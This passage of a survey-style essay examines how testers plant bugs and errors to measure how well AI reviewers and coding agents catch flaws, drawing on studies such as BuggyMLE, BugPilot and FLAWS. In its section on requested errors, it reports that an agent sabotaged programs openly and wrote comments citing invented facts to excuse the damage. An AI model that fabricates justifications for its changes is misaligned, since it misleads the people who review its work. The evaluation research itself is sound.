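All of these studies detected mutants by running them. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) instead had twelve language models review code without running it. The code was in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each model received a specification and one module (a self-contained part of a circuit design) and judged whether the module was correct. The models included Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B.

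For 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct module, a mutant of it, and a faulty module that a language model had written while attempting the task. Each of the twelve models reviewed every module, which gave 504 judgements of real faults and 504 of mutants. The models missed 28 of the real faults (5.6%) and 9 of the mutants (1.8%). A tester relying on the mutants would overstate the catch rate only slightly, at 98% instead of 94%, but would underestimate the number of faults the models miss by about two thirds.

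False alarms barely changed. The models rejected 22.0% of the correct modules in one set and 20.6% in the other, a difference of 7 judgements. Both sets contained the same correct modules, so this difference gives some idea of how much the answers vary between runs. The number of missed faults differed by 19.

Ten of the twelve models missed more real faults than mutants. The gap remains without Llama 3.3 70B, which missed by far the most. The other eleven models had 19 misses on real faults and 5 on mutants. But the 504 judgements concern only 42 real faults, and several models may have missed the same ones, so the evidence is weaker than 504 independent judgements would be. No single model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the two sets after correction for multiple comparisons.

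Misses were rare partly because some models rejected so much code. On the full benchmark of 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules, GPT-4.1 missed 2% of the faulty modules but rejected 59% of the correct ones. A model that rejects this much code will catch most planted flaws of any kind, which makes it hard to compare the difficulty of different kinds.

Mahmud also checked whether the models had found the actual faults in the full benchmark. Of 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, 94% came with an explanation that identified the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, labelling 74% of the faulty modules as buggy but correctly explaining the fault in only 41%. This check didn't cover the mutants, so the models could have labelled some of them buggy without identifying the fault.

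The real faults came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of models, and the modules in the benchmark were only 6 to 134 lines long. Cuadron and Gupta's review tests suggest that mistakes by current agents in larger programs may be much harder to find.

The models made 10 misses in 600 judgements across the benchmark's 50 mutants. Six of those misses involved a single operator, which swaps the two outcomes of a conditional expression. The miss rate for that operator was 5%, close to the rate for real faults. A better choice of operators might therefore narrow the gap between mutants and real faults, although six misses are too few to be confident about it.

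### When the oracle is wrong

Mahmud's benchmark also shows how much damage a few wrong labels can do. It used simulation as its oracle, requiring the correct module to pass a set of tests and the faulty one to fail them. Mahmud inspected suspicious failures and found that 6 of the original 120 "faulty" modules had no logical error. Three contained an explicit delay that made their output arrive too late for the simulated clock. The other three failed because of how the simulator handled the moment before the first clock signal.

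Those 6 modules accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses in the original benchmark. They also made most reviewers look unusually bad at catching bugs from one code generator, with miss rates of 30% to 50%. After Mahmud removed the modules, nine of the twelve models missed none of that generator's bugs.

These modules cause the same problem as equivalent mutants, but requiring a failed test doesn't filter them out, because they do fail a test. Someone has to check why the test failed. Even after the audit, one questionable item remained in the benchmark. All twelve models got it wrong because the specification didn't match the supposedly correct module.

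### Why tests and readers can disagree

A test runs the program and checks the result, so the same tests will detect any two faults that produce the same wrong results, however different the code looks. A mutant can therefore be useful for evaluating a test suite even if no programmer would have written it.

A reader can also use the surrounding code to spot a fault. Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to spot because they change a single visible symbol, whereas a language model's faulty code was written to look right. Many of the correct modules also came from a public benchmark that may have been in the models' training data, so a model that has learned the original might recognise a mutant as a slightly altered copy. Mahmud didn't test either explanation.

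Mutants also tend to leave evidence of what the programmer intended. If a mutation operator changes `> 30` to `>= 30`, the comment above it will still read "more than 30 days", and a reader can find the fault by noticing the contradiction. An agent that misreads the contract may write `>= 30`, explain in a comment that the fee starts on day 30, and add a test that confirms it. The code, comment and test then agree, so the reader has to check the contract to find the mistake. To make the mutant equally hard to find, a tester would have to change the comment and the test as well, which ordinary mutation operators don't do.

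## How do language models produce subtle errors, when asked and when not asked?

Unlike a mutation operator, a language model can change the code, the comment and the test together, so its mistakes can be consistent across all three. Testers can ask the model for an error, or they can give it ordinary programming work and collect the mistakes it makes. Several research teams argue that unrequested errors are more realistic. They are probably right, but much of their evidence is about how hard the errors are to repair rather than how realistic they are.

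### Errors on request

Testers usually request an error in a loop. The tester or the model chooses a place in a working program and a type of error, the model writes the change, and a script runs the changed program. If nothing breaks, the script rejects the change and the model can try again.

SWE-smith (John Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the usual point of comparison. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways that SWE-smith makes bugs. It applies fixed rules, as mutation tools do, has a language model rewrite a single function, or gives a model a past change to the project and has it regenerate the files without that change. SWE-smith keeps the result only if at least one existing test fails, and a language model then writes a bug report like one a user might post.

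The bugs a model produces depend on how much of the function it is shown. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) compares two of SWE-smith's methods. In LLM-Modify, the model sees the working function and has to put a bug into it. In LLM-Rewrite, the tester hides the function's code and the model has to write it again, so any bug is an accident. Suppose the description of the late-fee function mentions the 30 days and the 2% but not the exemption for disputed invoices. A model that writes the function from this description will charge customers for invoices they have disputed, a mistake that a new programmer could easily make too.

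To compare their own method with a plain request, Sonwane and colleagues wrote an instruction called BugInstruct and gave it to Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent in a collection of 128 Python projects. The instruction asked for subtle bugs that nobody could reliably find by reading the code. The agent had to separate the cause of each bug from the place where its symptom appears, make an existing test fail, and leave no comments pointing to the bug. The instruction also suggested five kinds of bug, all involving data that one part of a program changes while another part still relies on it.

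Following one of these suggestions, an agent might write this for the billing program:

```
def overdue_invoices(invoices, found=[]):
    for invoice in invoices:
        if invoice.days_overdue > 30:
            found.append(invoice)
    return found
```

Python creates the empty list only once. If the program calls the function for February and then for March, the second result still contains February's invoices, and some customers pay the fee twice. The code looks harmless, and a test that calls the function only once will pass.

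The agents followed the suggestions closely. When a language model sorted the bugs into ten types, most of those from BugInstruct fell into the two types that cover outdated records and shared data. SWE-smith's bugs tended to be wrong conditions. A tester who asks for subtle errors and gives a few examples will therefore get many errors like those examples, and has to ask specifically for other kinds, such as a missing part or a misread request.

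In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) started with 22 programs, each of which trains a machine-learning model for a past data-science competition. The agent explored a program and put errors wherever they seemed to fit, without a list of error types. A budget set how many files, separate places and lines it had to change.

A script then checked that the agent had met the budget and that the errors had an effect. The program had to crash or produce a clearly worse score, and if it finished, the score had to be valid. If higher scores are better and the clean program's scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the changed program's score $m$ had to satisfy

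$$m < \mu - 3\sigma$$

For example, if the clean program scored 0.900 on average with a standard deviation of 0.005, the changed one had to score below 0.885. If nobody had measured the variation between runs, the score had to worsen by at least 10%. An agent that failed the check received an explanation and could try again, up to five times.

When an agent makes twenty changes at once, a lower score doesn't show which of them are errors. Wu and colleagues had another agent undo the changes one by one until the score recovered, then apply each change separately to the clean program. Of the 364 changes the first agent made to the 22 programs, 97 had no material effect on the competition score, so a tester who labelled every change a flaw would have mislabelled up to about a quarter of them. Some of the 97 may still be mistakes, because a bug that is harmless on one dataset can do damage on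 another.

### When a requested error looks like sabotage

Wu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rate all 364 changes from 1 to 5 for how plausibly a competent engineer could have made them by accident. The mean rating was 3.40.

One change with the top rating involved a setting that a neural network needs during training. The correct program turns the setting on before every round, because the check after each round turns it off. The agent moved the instruction so that it ran only once, before the first round. In a program that identifies dog breeds, this stopped part of the network from updating for 44 of the 45 rounds. Changes rated 2 or 3 used familiar operations in the wrong place. One shuffled the images without shuffling their labels.

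The 21 changes rated 1 were open sabotage. The agent had damaged the program in a way nobody would do by accident and had added a comment to excuse it. The comments cited invented facts about the data or about a software library. In the billing program, such a change might look like this:

```
# The bank adds a 5% processing charge to every amount
fee = amount * 0.95 * 0.02
```

The bank adds no such charge. A comment like this can mislead an agent that trusts it, but it also gives the flaw away, because an agent can learn to suspect any odd number that comes with an explanation.

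Checking that the errors have an effect did not remove the sabotage. Of the 222 changes that Wu and colleagues kept for the easier levels of their benchmark, about 7% had a rating of 1, a slightly higher share than in the original set. The check may even encourage sabotage, because an agent that has run out of plausible ideas can still meet its budget and lower the score by doing blatant damage.

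The ratings came from a language model, so Wu and colleagues also asked a machine-learning practitioner to judge 30 of the 222 changes without seeing the model's ratings. The practitioner found 27 of the 30 plausible in a real project and agreed with the model's rating band for 27. These results are reassuring, but they come from only one person, and "plausible" is an easy standard to meet.

Agents repaired the realistic errors less often. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the changes rated 4 or 5 and 27% to 28% of the others. All ten models that Wu and colleagues examined bug by bug showed the same tendency. As with the airport's X-ray images, the less convincing fakes were easier. But many of the highly rated changes were questionable choices, such as discarding too much of the training data, and the only evidence against them was the lower score. An agent that left them alone may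 have assumed that someone had chosen them deliberately. Late fees are a better subject for planted flaws because the contract defines what is correct.

### Errors nobody requested

In Sonwane and colleagues' own method, FeatAdd, the agent's instructions never mention bugs. The agent, again Claude Sonnet 4, is told to think of a useful new feature for a project and build it. It must make related changes in at least two files without breaking anything that already works. When the agent has finished, a script runs the project's existing tests. If any fail, the agent has introduced a bug unintentionally.

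In the billing example, the agent might decide to add part payments. It changes the `amount` field of an invoice to hold what the customer still owes, but the refund code reads the same field. If the company cancels an order after the customer has paid $600 of $1,000, the program now refunds $400 instead of $600, and an old refund test fails. The agent has changed the comments and the new feature's tests to match the new meaning of `amount`, so they don't reveal the mistake.

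The errors are not quite a natural sample of what agents get wrong because, according to the paper's outline of the procedure, an agent that has broken nothing keeps changing the code until a test fails. FeatAdd also finds only damage to older parts of the program. The agent invents the feature, so there is no independent specification for judging whether the feature itself is right.

As in Mahmud's circuit benchmark, a failing test doesn't prove that the program is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an agent added a new category of data to Faker, a library that generates fictitious data. An old test then failed because it compared the categories with a fixed list that lacked the new one. In another example, the test failed with a message congratulating the programmer on improving the contrast of some colours. In a third, only the examples in the documentation failed, and the program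 seems to work correctly, according to the bug report. At least three of the nine examples printed in the paper, which were chosen to illustrate different types, are therefore doubtful as bugs.

FeatAdd's automatic bug reports hide this problem. A language model writes each report from the failed test's output and treats the test as correct, so the report about Faker describes a category as "unexpected". If the billing agent adds a column for part payments to the monthly report, a test written for the old columns will fail in the same way, and someone has to decide whether the program or the test is out of date.

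Other examples are real bugs. A change to typeguard, a library that checks whether data has the right type, caused some objects to stay in memory after the program had finished with them. No programmer would add this leak on purpose, and it is easy to overlook.

Sonwane and colleagues point out that these bugs could become scarce as agents get better at adding features. A tester could switch to a weaker agent, but would then collect that agent's mistakes instead of a stronger agent's.

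### Harvesting failed attempts

Testers can also use mistakes that agents have already made in other people's experiments. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and many developers have published the solutions their agents wrote for it. Some wrong solutions pass its tests. SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests for the same problems, rejects 2,682 of the 14,446 published solutions that passed the original tests, or 18.6%.

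Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on 90 of these solutions, all to problems in Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but by the strict tests 60 were wrong and 30 were correct. The correct ones could serve as clean controls. Because the harvested mistakes passed the original tests, an agent has to think of a new test or read carefully to catch them. This is an advantage over SWE-smith and FeatAdd, which keep a bug only if an existing test can detect it.

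Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every solution at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. They could run code and write their own tests. Opus at high effort caught the most wrong solutions but still accepted 45% of them. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted wrong solutions in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). In Mahmud's experiment with circuit designs, reviewers missed only 1.8% of mutants. The two miss rates are only loosely comparable, because the models and the code were different and Mahmud's reviewers rejected far more correct code. But the gap is large enough to suggest that harvested mistakes are much harder to notice than mutants.

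Labeling the solutions correctly takes more work than the size of the collection suggests. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 solutions after the experiment and changed 11 labels. Eight solutions labeled wrong were acceptable, and most of them had been mislabeled because the strict test required a detail of the official solution, such as the exact wording of a message. Three labeled correct failed on some input that no test had tried. The rates above use the corrected labels, 55 wrong and 35 correct.

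For 32 of the 55 solutions, the original problem description may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. The other 23 alone don't support the study's finding that more effort makes reviewers accept fewer wrong solutions, for any of the three models. This may be partly because so few solutions are left.

Suppose the accountant once asked an agent to stop charging late fees on disputed invoices. The agent removed the fees from the invoices but didn't correct the total in the monthly report, and the tests at the time checked only invoices. A tester can use this attempt as a flaw, because a total that includes fees nobody owes is wrong however the request is interpreted. But if the agent had only failed to refund fees charged before the customer complained, it would be unclear whether to label that a flaw, because the accountant never said what should happen to those fees.

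### Training a model on reversed repairs

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, to introduce bugs into correct files, using programmers' bug fixes in reverse. A project's history contains the code from before and after each fix, so reversing the order gives an example of how to introduce the bug. They collected 13,407 such examples from 688 projects, none of which were in SWE-bench Verified, where they later tried the method out.

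In an extended version called SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model writes an instruction in English instead of editing the code itself. The instruction describes the place, the current behaviour and the change to make. A separate model carries it out without being told that the change will introduce a bug. Chen and colleagues hid the purpose so that this second model would not fall back on its own idea of a bug. Hiding the purpose should also prevent excuses like the invented bank charge, since a model given what looks like a routine edit has no reason to explain away a flaw.

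For example, an online shop's program might once have credited the same payment twice when the bank resent a file, and the developers might have fixed this by comparing transaction numbers. After training on many such fixes, the model might read the billing program and write, "Match payments by customer and amount instead of by transaction number." The second model would make that change. When a customer then pays two invoices of $500, the program treats the second payment as a duplicate and, 31 days after the due date, charges a late fee on an invoice the customer has paid.

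The extended version produced usable bugs much more reliably than the direct one. Chen and colleagues allowed up to five attempts for each file from SWE-bench Verified. They counted a file as a success if at least one attempt made a passing test fail through a nontrivial change, which ruled out edits such as deleting a function's contents. The success rate was 94.0% for the extended version, SWE-at-Scale+, 72.6% for the direct version and 72.2% for the best variant of LLM-Rewrite. FeatAdd did considerably worse, because an agent adding a feature may do it correctly.

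These rates are higher than the yield, which is the share of individual candidates that survive the checks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $y$, the chance of at least one success in five is

$$1-(1-y)^5$$

A yield of 43% is enough to reach 94%. Yield also depends on how much randomness the tester allows in the model's output. In a separate trial of the direct version, yield fell from 69.0% at the lowest randomness setting to 23.4% at the highest.

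The two versions of SWE-at-Scale differ in secrecy, but also because only the extended one describes the bug in words before anybody writes it. Comparing them therefore can't show how much hiding the purpose helps.

### Harder to repair, but more realistic?

Both BugPilot and SWE-at-Scale emphasize how rarely agents can repair the bugs. The following table gives the percentage of bugs that each model repaired in Sonwane and colleagues' experiment. R2E-Gym, in the first row, is a collection of bugs made by undoing real changes by human programmers.

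| Source of the bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 63.5 | 32.8 | 68.7 |
| SWE-smith | 65.9 | 29.4 | 77.5 |
| BugInstruct | 54.6 | 13.4 | 67.8 |
| FeatAdd | 41.4 | 18.5 | 53.4 |

Sonwane and colleagues write that FeatAdd's bugs, which were unrequested, were the hardest for all three models to repair. Their figures contradict this for GPT-4o, which repaired 18.5% of the unrequested bugs and 13.4% of the requested ones.

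Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. Where they used several models to write the bugs, the table gives the range.

| Source of the bugs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real) | 92 | 70 | 94 | 97 |
| LLM-Modify | 75–80 | 36–56 | 52–59 | 64–67 |
| LLM-Rewrite | 61–71 | 25–39 | 45–48 | 56–73 |
| FeatAdd | 59 | 38 | 62 | 62 |
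| SWE-at-Scale | 48 | 32 | 42 | 44 |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33 | 17 | 35 | 37 |

FeatAdd's bugs no longer stand out here, and for GLM-5.3-Flash they were the easiest of all the synthetic bugs. But each FeatAdd figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points or more, because Chen and colleagues seem to have had only 29 of these bugs (before rounding, all four figures are exact multiples of 1/29). SWE-at-Scale+ was the hardest source for every model. The paper makes a similar claim for the direct version, but there one set of LLM-Rewrite bugs was harder for GPT-5.4-mini (25% against 32%).

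The real bugs in the first row were by far the easiest to repair, so SWE-at-Scale+ is further from matching their difficulty than the simple request to modify a function. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the synthetic bugs, because people screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified to make sure that agents could solve them, and models may have seen the published solutions during training. Still, a low repair rate isn't evidence that bugs are realistic.

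A tester can make repairs harder without making any bug more realistic. Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 95% of Wu and colleagues' programs when they contained one bug, but only 9% when they contained 23 to 60 bugs and were about twice as long. An unclear bug report would also lower the repair rate, and a language model writes the reports in SWE-smith, BugPilot and SWE-at-Scale.

Repair rates are also weak evidence of how well an agent notices errors, since the agent knows from the start that something is wrong. If the monthly report comes out blank, the accountant will notice at once, even if the cause takes a day to find. But a fee that is wrong only on day 30 may go unnoticed for years, even though almost anyone could correct it.

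The size of FeatAdd's changes is similarly weak evidence of how realistic its bugs are. The changes involve 4.2 files on average, but that counts the whole feature in which a bug occurred. The average of 1.2 files for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified counts only the repair. About half of FeatAdd's files were new, and about half of the lines were documentation, so the actual mistake may be as small as in a real bug. It is surrounded by a lot of unrelated work, which is fairly realistic for an agent, and a reviewer has to read through all of it.

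### Spread of types

A language model sorted the bugs in both projects into types. In Sonwane and colleagues' data, FeatAdd's bugs were spread most evenly across the types and resembled the human bugs more closely than SWE-smith's or BugInstruct's did. This is better evidence of realism than the repair rates, because it includes a comparison with real bugs. However, it covers only the mix of types, and the real bugs were ones that somebody had noticed and repaired.

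Chen and colleagues measured how many types of bug a method can produce in a single file. For each file they calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of usable bugs that belong to type $k$. Entropy is 0 if all the bugs have the same type, 1 if two types are equally common and 2 if four are. After 200 attempts per file, SWE-at-Scale averaged 2.06 and LLM-Modify 1.22, the equivalent of about four equally common types against a little over two. LLM-Modify also repeated itself more. Only 62% of its usable changes were unique, compared with 88% for SWE-at-Scale.

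So training a model on real repairs seems to produce more varied bugs than repeatedly asking it for one. But a varied mix can still be unrealistic. Chen and colleagues deliberately balanced the types in their training data as far as they could. If three quarters of the real bugs in a file are wrong conditions, a method that produces four types equally often has higher entropy than one that matches the real proportions, but its mix is less realistic.

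Sonwane and colleagues also use training results to suggest that FeatAdd's bugs are more like human ones than BugInstruct's are. They took a model already trained on repairs of other bugs and trained it further on repairs of one kind of bug. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.9% to 51.9% with FeatAdd's bugs and didn't change with BugInstruct's. But if similarity to human bugs explained the difference, R2E-Gym's bugs, which come from changes that people actually made, should have helped at least as much as FeatAdd's, and they raised the rate only to 50.7%. With a smaller model, the same further training on FeatAdd's bugs lowered the success rate from 41.1% to 40.4%. How useful bugs are for training evidently depends on more than their realism.

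### When judges prefer the fakes

Chen and colleagues asked three software engineers to judge realism directly. The engineers compared pairs of synthetic and real bugs from the same context, each with its bug report, and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter in practice. By majority vote, they chose the synthetic bug in 61.2% of pairs for SWE-at-Scale+, 55.9% for SWE-at-Scale and 51.8% for the best variant of LLM-Rewrite. LLM-Modify scored much lower, which supports the view that plain requests produce less convincing bugs.

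Chen and colleagues treat a higher percentage as better throughout, but above 50% a higher percentage no longer means a closer resemblance to real bugs. Engineers who couldn't tell the two apart would choose the synthetic bug about half the time. At 61%, someone who guessed that the more plausible bug in each pair was the fake would be right 61% of the time. Measured by distance from 50%, LLM-Rewrite, at 51.8%, came closer to real bugs than either version of SWE-at-Scale.

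The engineers were probably judging how typical a bug looked. Real projects contain many strange bugs that depend on an old decision or an unusual customer, while a model trained on thousands of repairs tends to produce common patterns. The bug reports may also have influenced the engineers, since a language model's report is often tidier than a user's. If testers chose planted flaws by this kind of vote, they would leave out the strange bugs, including some that an agent is least likely to notice.

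## How are errors put into real documents, papers and records?

Contracts and reports don't come with tests, as programs often do, so a tester who plants an error in a document needs to choose a claim that can be checked against something else in the same document.

The tester starts with a real document, preferably one too recent for the model to have seen in training, and changes a checkable claim in it. The tester then updates every passage that depends on the claim, except the one that should expose the error, and records the change in an answer key.

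In the billing example, the March report lists three late payers. Bell's overdue invoice is for $8,000, so the 2% late fee is $160. The other two fees are $240 and $100. The tester changes Bell's fee to $260.

| Passage in the report | Original | Careless edit | Consistent edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell's overdue invoice | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Bell's late fee | $160 | $260 | $260 |
| Total late fees | $500 | $500 | $600 |
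| Change from February's $400 | up 25% | up 25% | up 50% |
| Bell's share of the fees | 32% | 32% | 43% |

The careless edit leaves three contradictions. Bell's fee isn't 2% of $8,000, the three fees no longer add up to $500, and $260 is 52% of $500, not 32%. After the consistent edit, only the first remains.

Extra contradictions make a flaw easier to catch. If an agent had an independent 30% chance of noticing each contradiction, it would catch 66% of the flaws that create three contradictions. The test would then overstate how carefully the agent checks late fees.

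The tester can also change too many related figures. If the tester changes the amount of Bell's invoice to $13,000 in the report, the whole report is consistent, and only the invoice itself or the bank's file can expose the error. This is a good test of whether an agent opens its sources, but it is unfair to a reviewer who has only the report.

If a program generates a report, rerunning it updates everything that depends on a change. In a document that people wrote, someone has to find the affected passages, and they aren't always obvious. For example, changing the description of an algorithm's goal can make a statement about its running time wrong ten pages later.

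### Where the errors come from

For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026), finance experts wrote "error seeds", examples of common errors they had seen in real financial documents, and sorted them into 15 types. GPT-4o then wrote similar errors into new documents, one short fragment at a time. For contradictions, the fragment combined passages that shared a figure or a term, and sometimes the first and last paragraphs of the document. The resulting benchmark has 4,123 errors in 973 documents, most of them Chinese.

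GPT-4o first checked whether each error suited its context, then five experts made the final selection. They deleted an error if the altered sentence was correct, if nothing in the context showed that it was wrong, or if it caused a second error elsewhere. Deleting errors of the last kind is simpler than repairing the other passages, but it probably favours facts that a document mentions only once, and the most important figures in a report usually appear several times.

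GPT-4o caught 67% of the errors, but only 38% of its reports were right. The benchmark combines the two into an F1 score. If $P$ is the share of reports that are right and $R$ is the catch rate, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which gives GPT-4o 48%. Its score was 52% on errors that need only general knowledge, such as a date of 30 February, and 38% on those that need financial reasoning, such as contradictory clauses. These results date from May 2025, and GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had written the errors. The scoring was also strict, since a model got no credit for finding the right sentence if it chose the wrong type of error.

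Using recent documents led GPT-4o to flag a mention of a first-quarter 2025 report as an impossible date, presumably because its training data ended before 2025.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) bases its errors on each paper's claims instead of a list of error types. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 listed the main claims of each of 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. For every claim, the model wrote an error that would invalidate it, changing several passages if necessary to keep the paper coherent. The answer key contains every passage related to the error, and a reviewer gets credit for pointing to any of them.

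Xi and colleagues then had the model that wrote each error try to find it in a fresh session, and they discarded the errors it found. After this and a check for obvious errors, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT 5's remained. Some of the altered papers then failed to compile. The final benchmark contains 713 errors, one from each paper that compiled.

GPT 5 did best on the benchmark, but it found only 39% of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages and 9% when it could name one. We can't infer much from these rates about how often it would catch an ordinary mistake, because the filter had removed most of the errors that models find easily. An error that a model misses once isn't necessarily very hard to find. GPT 5 later found 31% of the errors that it had written and then missed, although the final scoring was more lenient.

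### Contradictions between distant sections

Some planted flaws are contradictions between passages that aren't wrong on their own. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) used four long business documents with four contradictions in each. In a software agreement, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another gave a court in Tokyo exclusive jurisdiction over termination. Each document had a matching version without the contradictions. Fukui doesn't say whether the documents were genuine.

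When a single agent read the whole document, nine of the ten model configurations missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions. The tenth, Llama 3.3 70B, missed 96%. Fukui then divided each document among five agents and combined their reviews into one report, as some commercial systems do with long documents. The same nine configurations then missed between 74% and 100%.

The section labels the agents received in this experiment didn't match the documents. Fukui corrected them and repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 on two documents. The catch rate still fell from 88% to 15%, so the wrong labels don't explain the drop, at least for that model.

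A system that divides documents in this way could do well on a set of planted typos and wrong sums, because one agent can find each error without help from the others. In the billing work, it might check every line of the contract and still miss that section 4 charges late fees after 30 days while an appendix gives customers 45 days. Some of the planted flaws need to span distant sections to reveal this weakness.

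The models had low catch rates, but they also raised few false alarms on the matched clean documents. With the document divided, the false alarm rate was between 0% and 9%. However, the language model judge seems to have checked reviews of the clean documents only for the contradictions that Fukui had removed, so other unfounded complaints may not have counted. The results also depend on just 16 contradictions, which each model reviewed many times.

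### Inserting, altering and deleting text

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 error types. The first version was too easy, so Litvak made the errors harder by deleting text as well as changing it. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that the analysis required, and another removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

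The best system, GPT-5.5 at high effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, because different models noticed different errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed from a paper the preregistration details (a public plan filed before the study) and a statement that the researchers had reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that gave the result they wanted.

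Omissions are harder to catch, probably because the reader has to know what should have been there. An inserted or altered statement can conflict with something else in the document, but after a deletion every remaining sentence may be true.

| Change | Example in the billing report | What exposes it | Main risk for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | A sentence says that new customers pay no late fees | The contract, or a fee charged to a new customer | The new sentence may look out of place |
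| Alter | Bell's fee becomes $260 | The invoice amount and the 2% rate | Other passages may still reflect the old figure |
| Delete | A warning disappears that the bank's file lacked two days of payments | The file's dates, or a rule that reports must state missing data | The report may be acceptable without the sentence |

Some omissions in He and colleagues' benchmark are easier to notice because they leave a visible gap, such as a sentence that gives a plot's area as "square meters" without a number. GPT-4o caught 74% of missing numbers but only 49% of omissions that left a complete sentence, such as a coal price without the usual comparison with the previous week. For Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, the rates were 41% and 19%. The models' instructions described both kinds of omission, so an agent without that warning would probably catch fewer.

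Omissions also make the answer key harder to write. A paper without a preregistration statement isn't necessarily wrong, because the study may never have been preregistered. A careful reviewer can only ask about it, so the tester should count a specific question as a catch. For a billing report, the tester could use a company checklist or the previous month's report to establish what belongs in it.

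Litvak's paper doesn't give the total number of deletions, so readers can't calculate a catch rate for them. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 of the planted errors. The other comments may have described many real problems in the original papers, many invented ones, or both.

### How testers set subtlety

A tester can make an error subtler by changing a figure by a smaller amount, moving the evidence further from the error, or requiring more knowledge to recognise the problem. An error's position also affects how hard it is to find. When He and colleagues compared positions for nine models, eight did worse on errors in the middle of a document than on errors near the end.

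*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) defined three levels for each of four error types. It used 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Each preprint had one clean copy and three altered copies. Each altered copy contained one error of every type, and each type appeared at a different level in each of the three copies. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors.

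| Error type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | The abstract and the text differ in the second decimal place | Two digits change places | Percentages add up to more than 100 |
| Citation | A quoted measurement is off by about its margin of error | The text credits a source with the wrong method | The text reverses the source's conclusion |
| Mathematics | A minor term has the wrong sign | The wrong operation appears in a formula | The units make no sense |
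| General | A typo | The methods and the results disagree | The abstract contradicts the text |

Most systems caught more errors as the level rose from subtle to clear to blatant, so the levels reflect how easy an error is to catch compared with others of the same type. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that the levels aren't comparable across types. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 80% of the number errors but only 18% of the citation errors, even though both groups had the same mix of levels.

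The levels describe how badly the text departs from the truth, but difficulty depends on what the reader needs to notice the error. Anyone can see that percentages adding up to 130 are wrong. A sentence that reverses a source's conclusion is just as wrong, but it can look normal to someone who hasn't read the source. A billing report could state that the contract charges 5% instead of 2%, and an agent that never opens the contract might have no reason to doubt it.

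Difficulty also depends on the model's prior knowledge. GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the citation errors in machine learning but only 18% in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues judged that general knowledge of the field was enough to detect 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning and 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models' knowledge of the machine-learning literature also seemed better. However, different models wrote the errors for the two fields, so some of the gap may come from how the errors were written.

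A reviewer that can open a cited source may not do so. On the astrophysics set, the coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and it caught at most 27% of the citation errors. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, has to retrieve the cited papers, and it caught 47%. Instructions also had a large effect. When asked in one sentence to write a referee report, Claude Code only read the paper and caught 29% of all the errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote scripts to check the numbers and caught 61%. A catch rate therefore applies only to the tools and instructions used in the test.

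Altered claims can be quite easy to find with full access to the evidence. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into records of research by AI agents. An auditing agent with access to the records identified the errors with an F1 score of 96.5%. In a separate test, people looked for planted errors with either an auditing agent's help or only the paper and code. The proportion of their findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high with the agent's help.

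Difficulty levels are useful only if the system under test can handle at least the easier ones. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, made 120 sets of synthetic audit documents, with five types of error at four levels of difficulty. They gave the sets to an early system for finding debts missing from a company's accounts. The parts of the system didn't yet work together properly, and the software monitoring it couldn't distinguish sets with planted errors from clean ones. Four of the five researchers work for a company called Reins AI, but this result does little to promote it. The result suggests that a tester should begin with a few blatant errors, and make subtler ones only if the system reacts to those.

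Difficulty levels based on measured catch rates would be easier to compare across types of flaw. The tester could run several reference models and call a flaw hard if few of them catch it. FLAWS does a crude version of this with one model, and its results show that the choice of model matters. All five reviewers in that study found fewer of the errors that GPT 5 had written and filtered than of those from Gemini. GPT 5 may have written harder errors, or it may have been better at filtering out the easy ones.

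### Do these errors resemble real ones?

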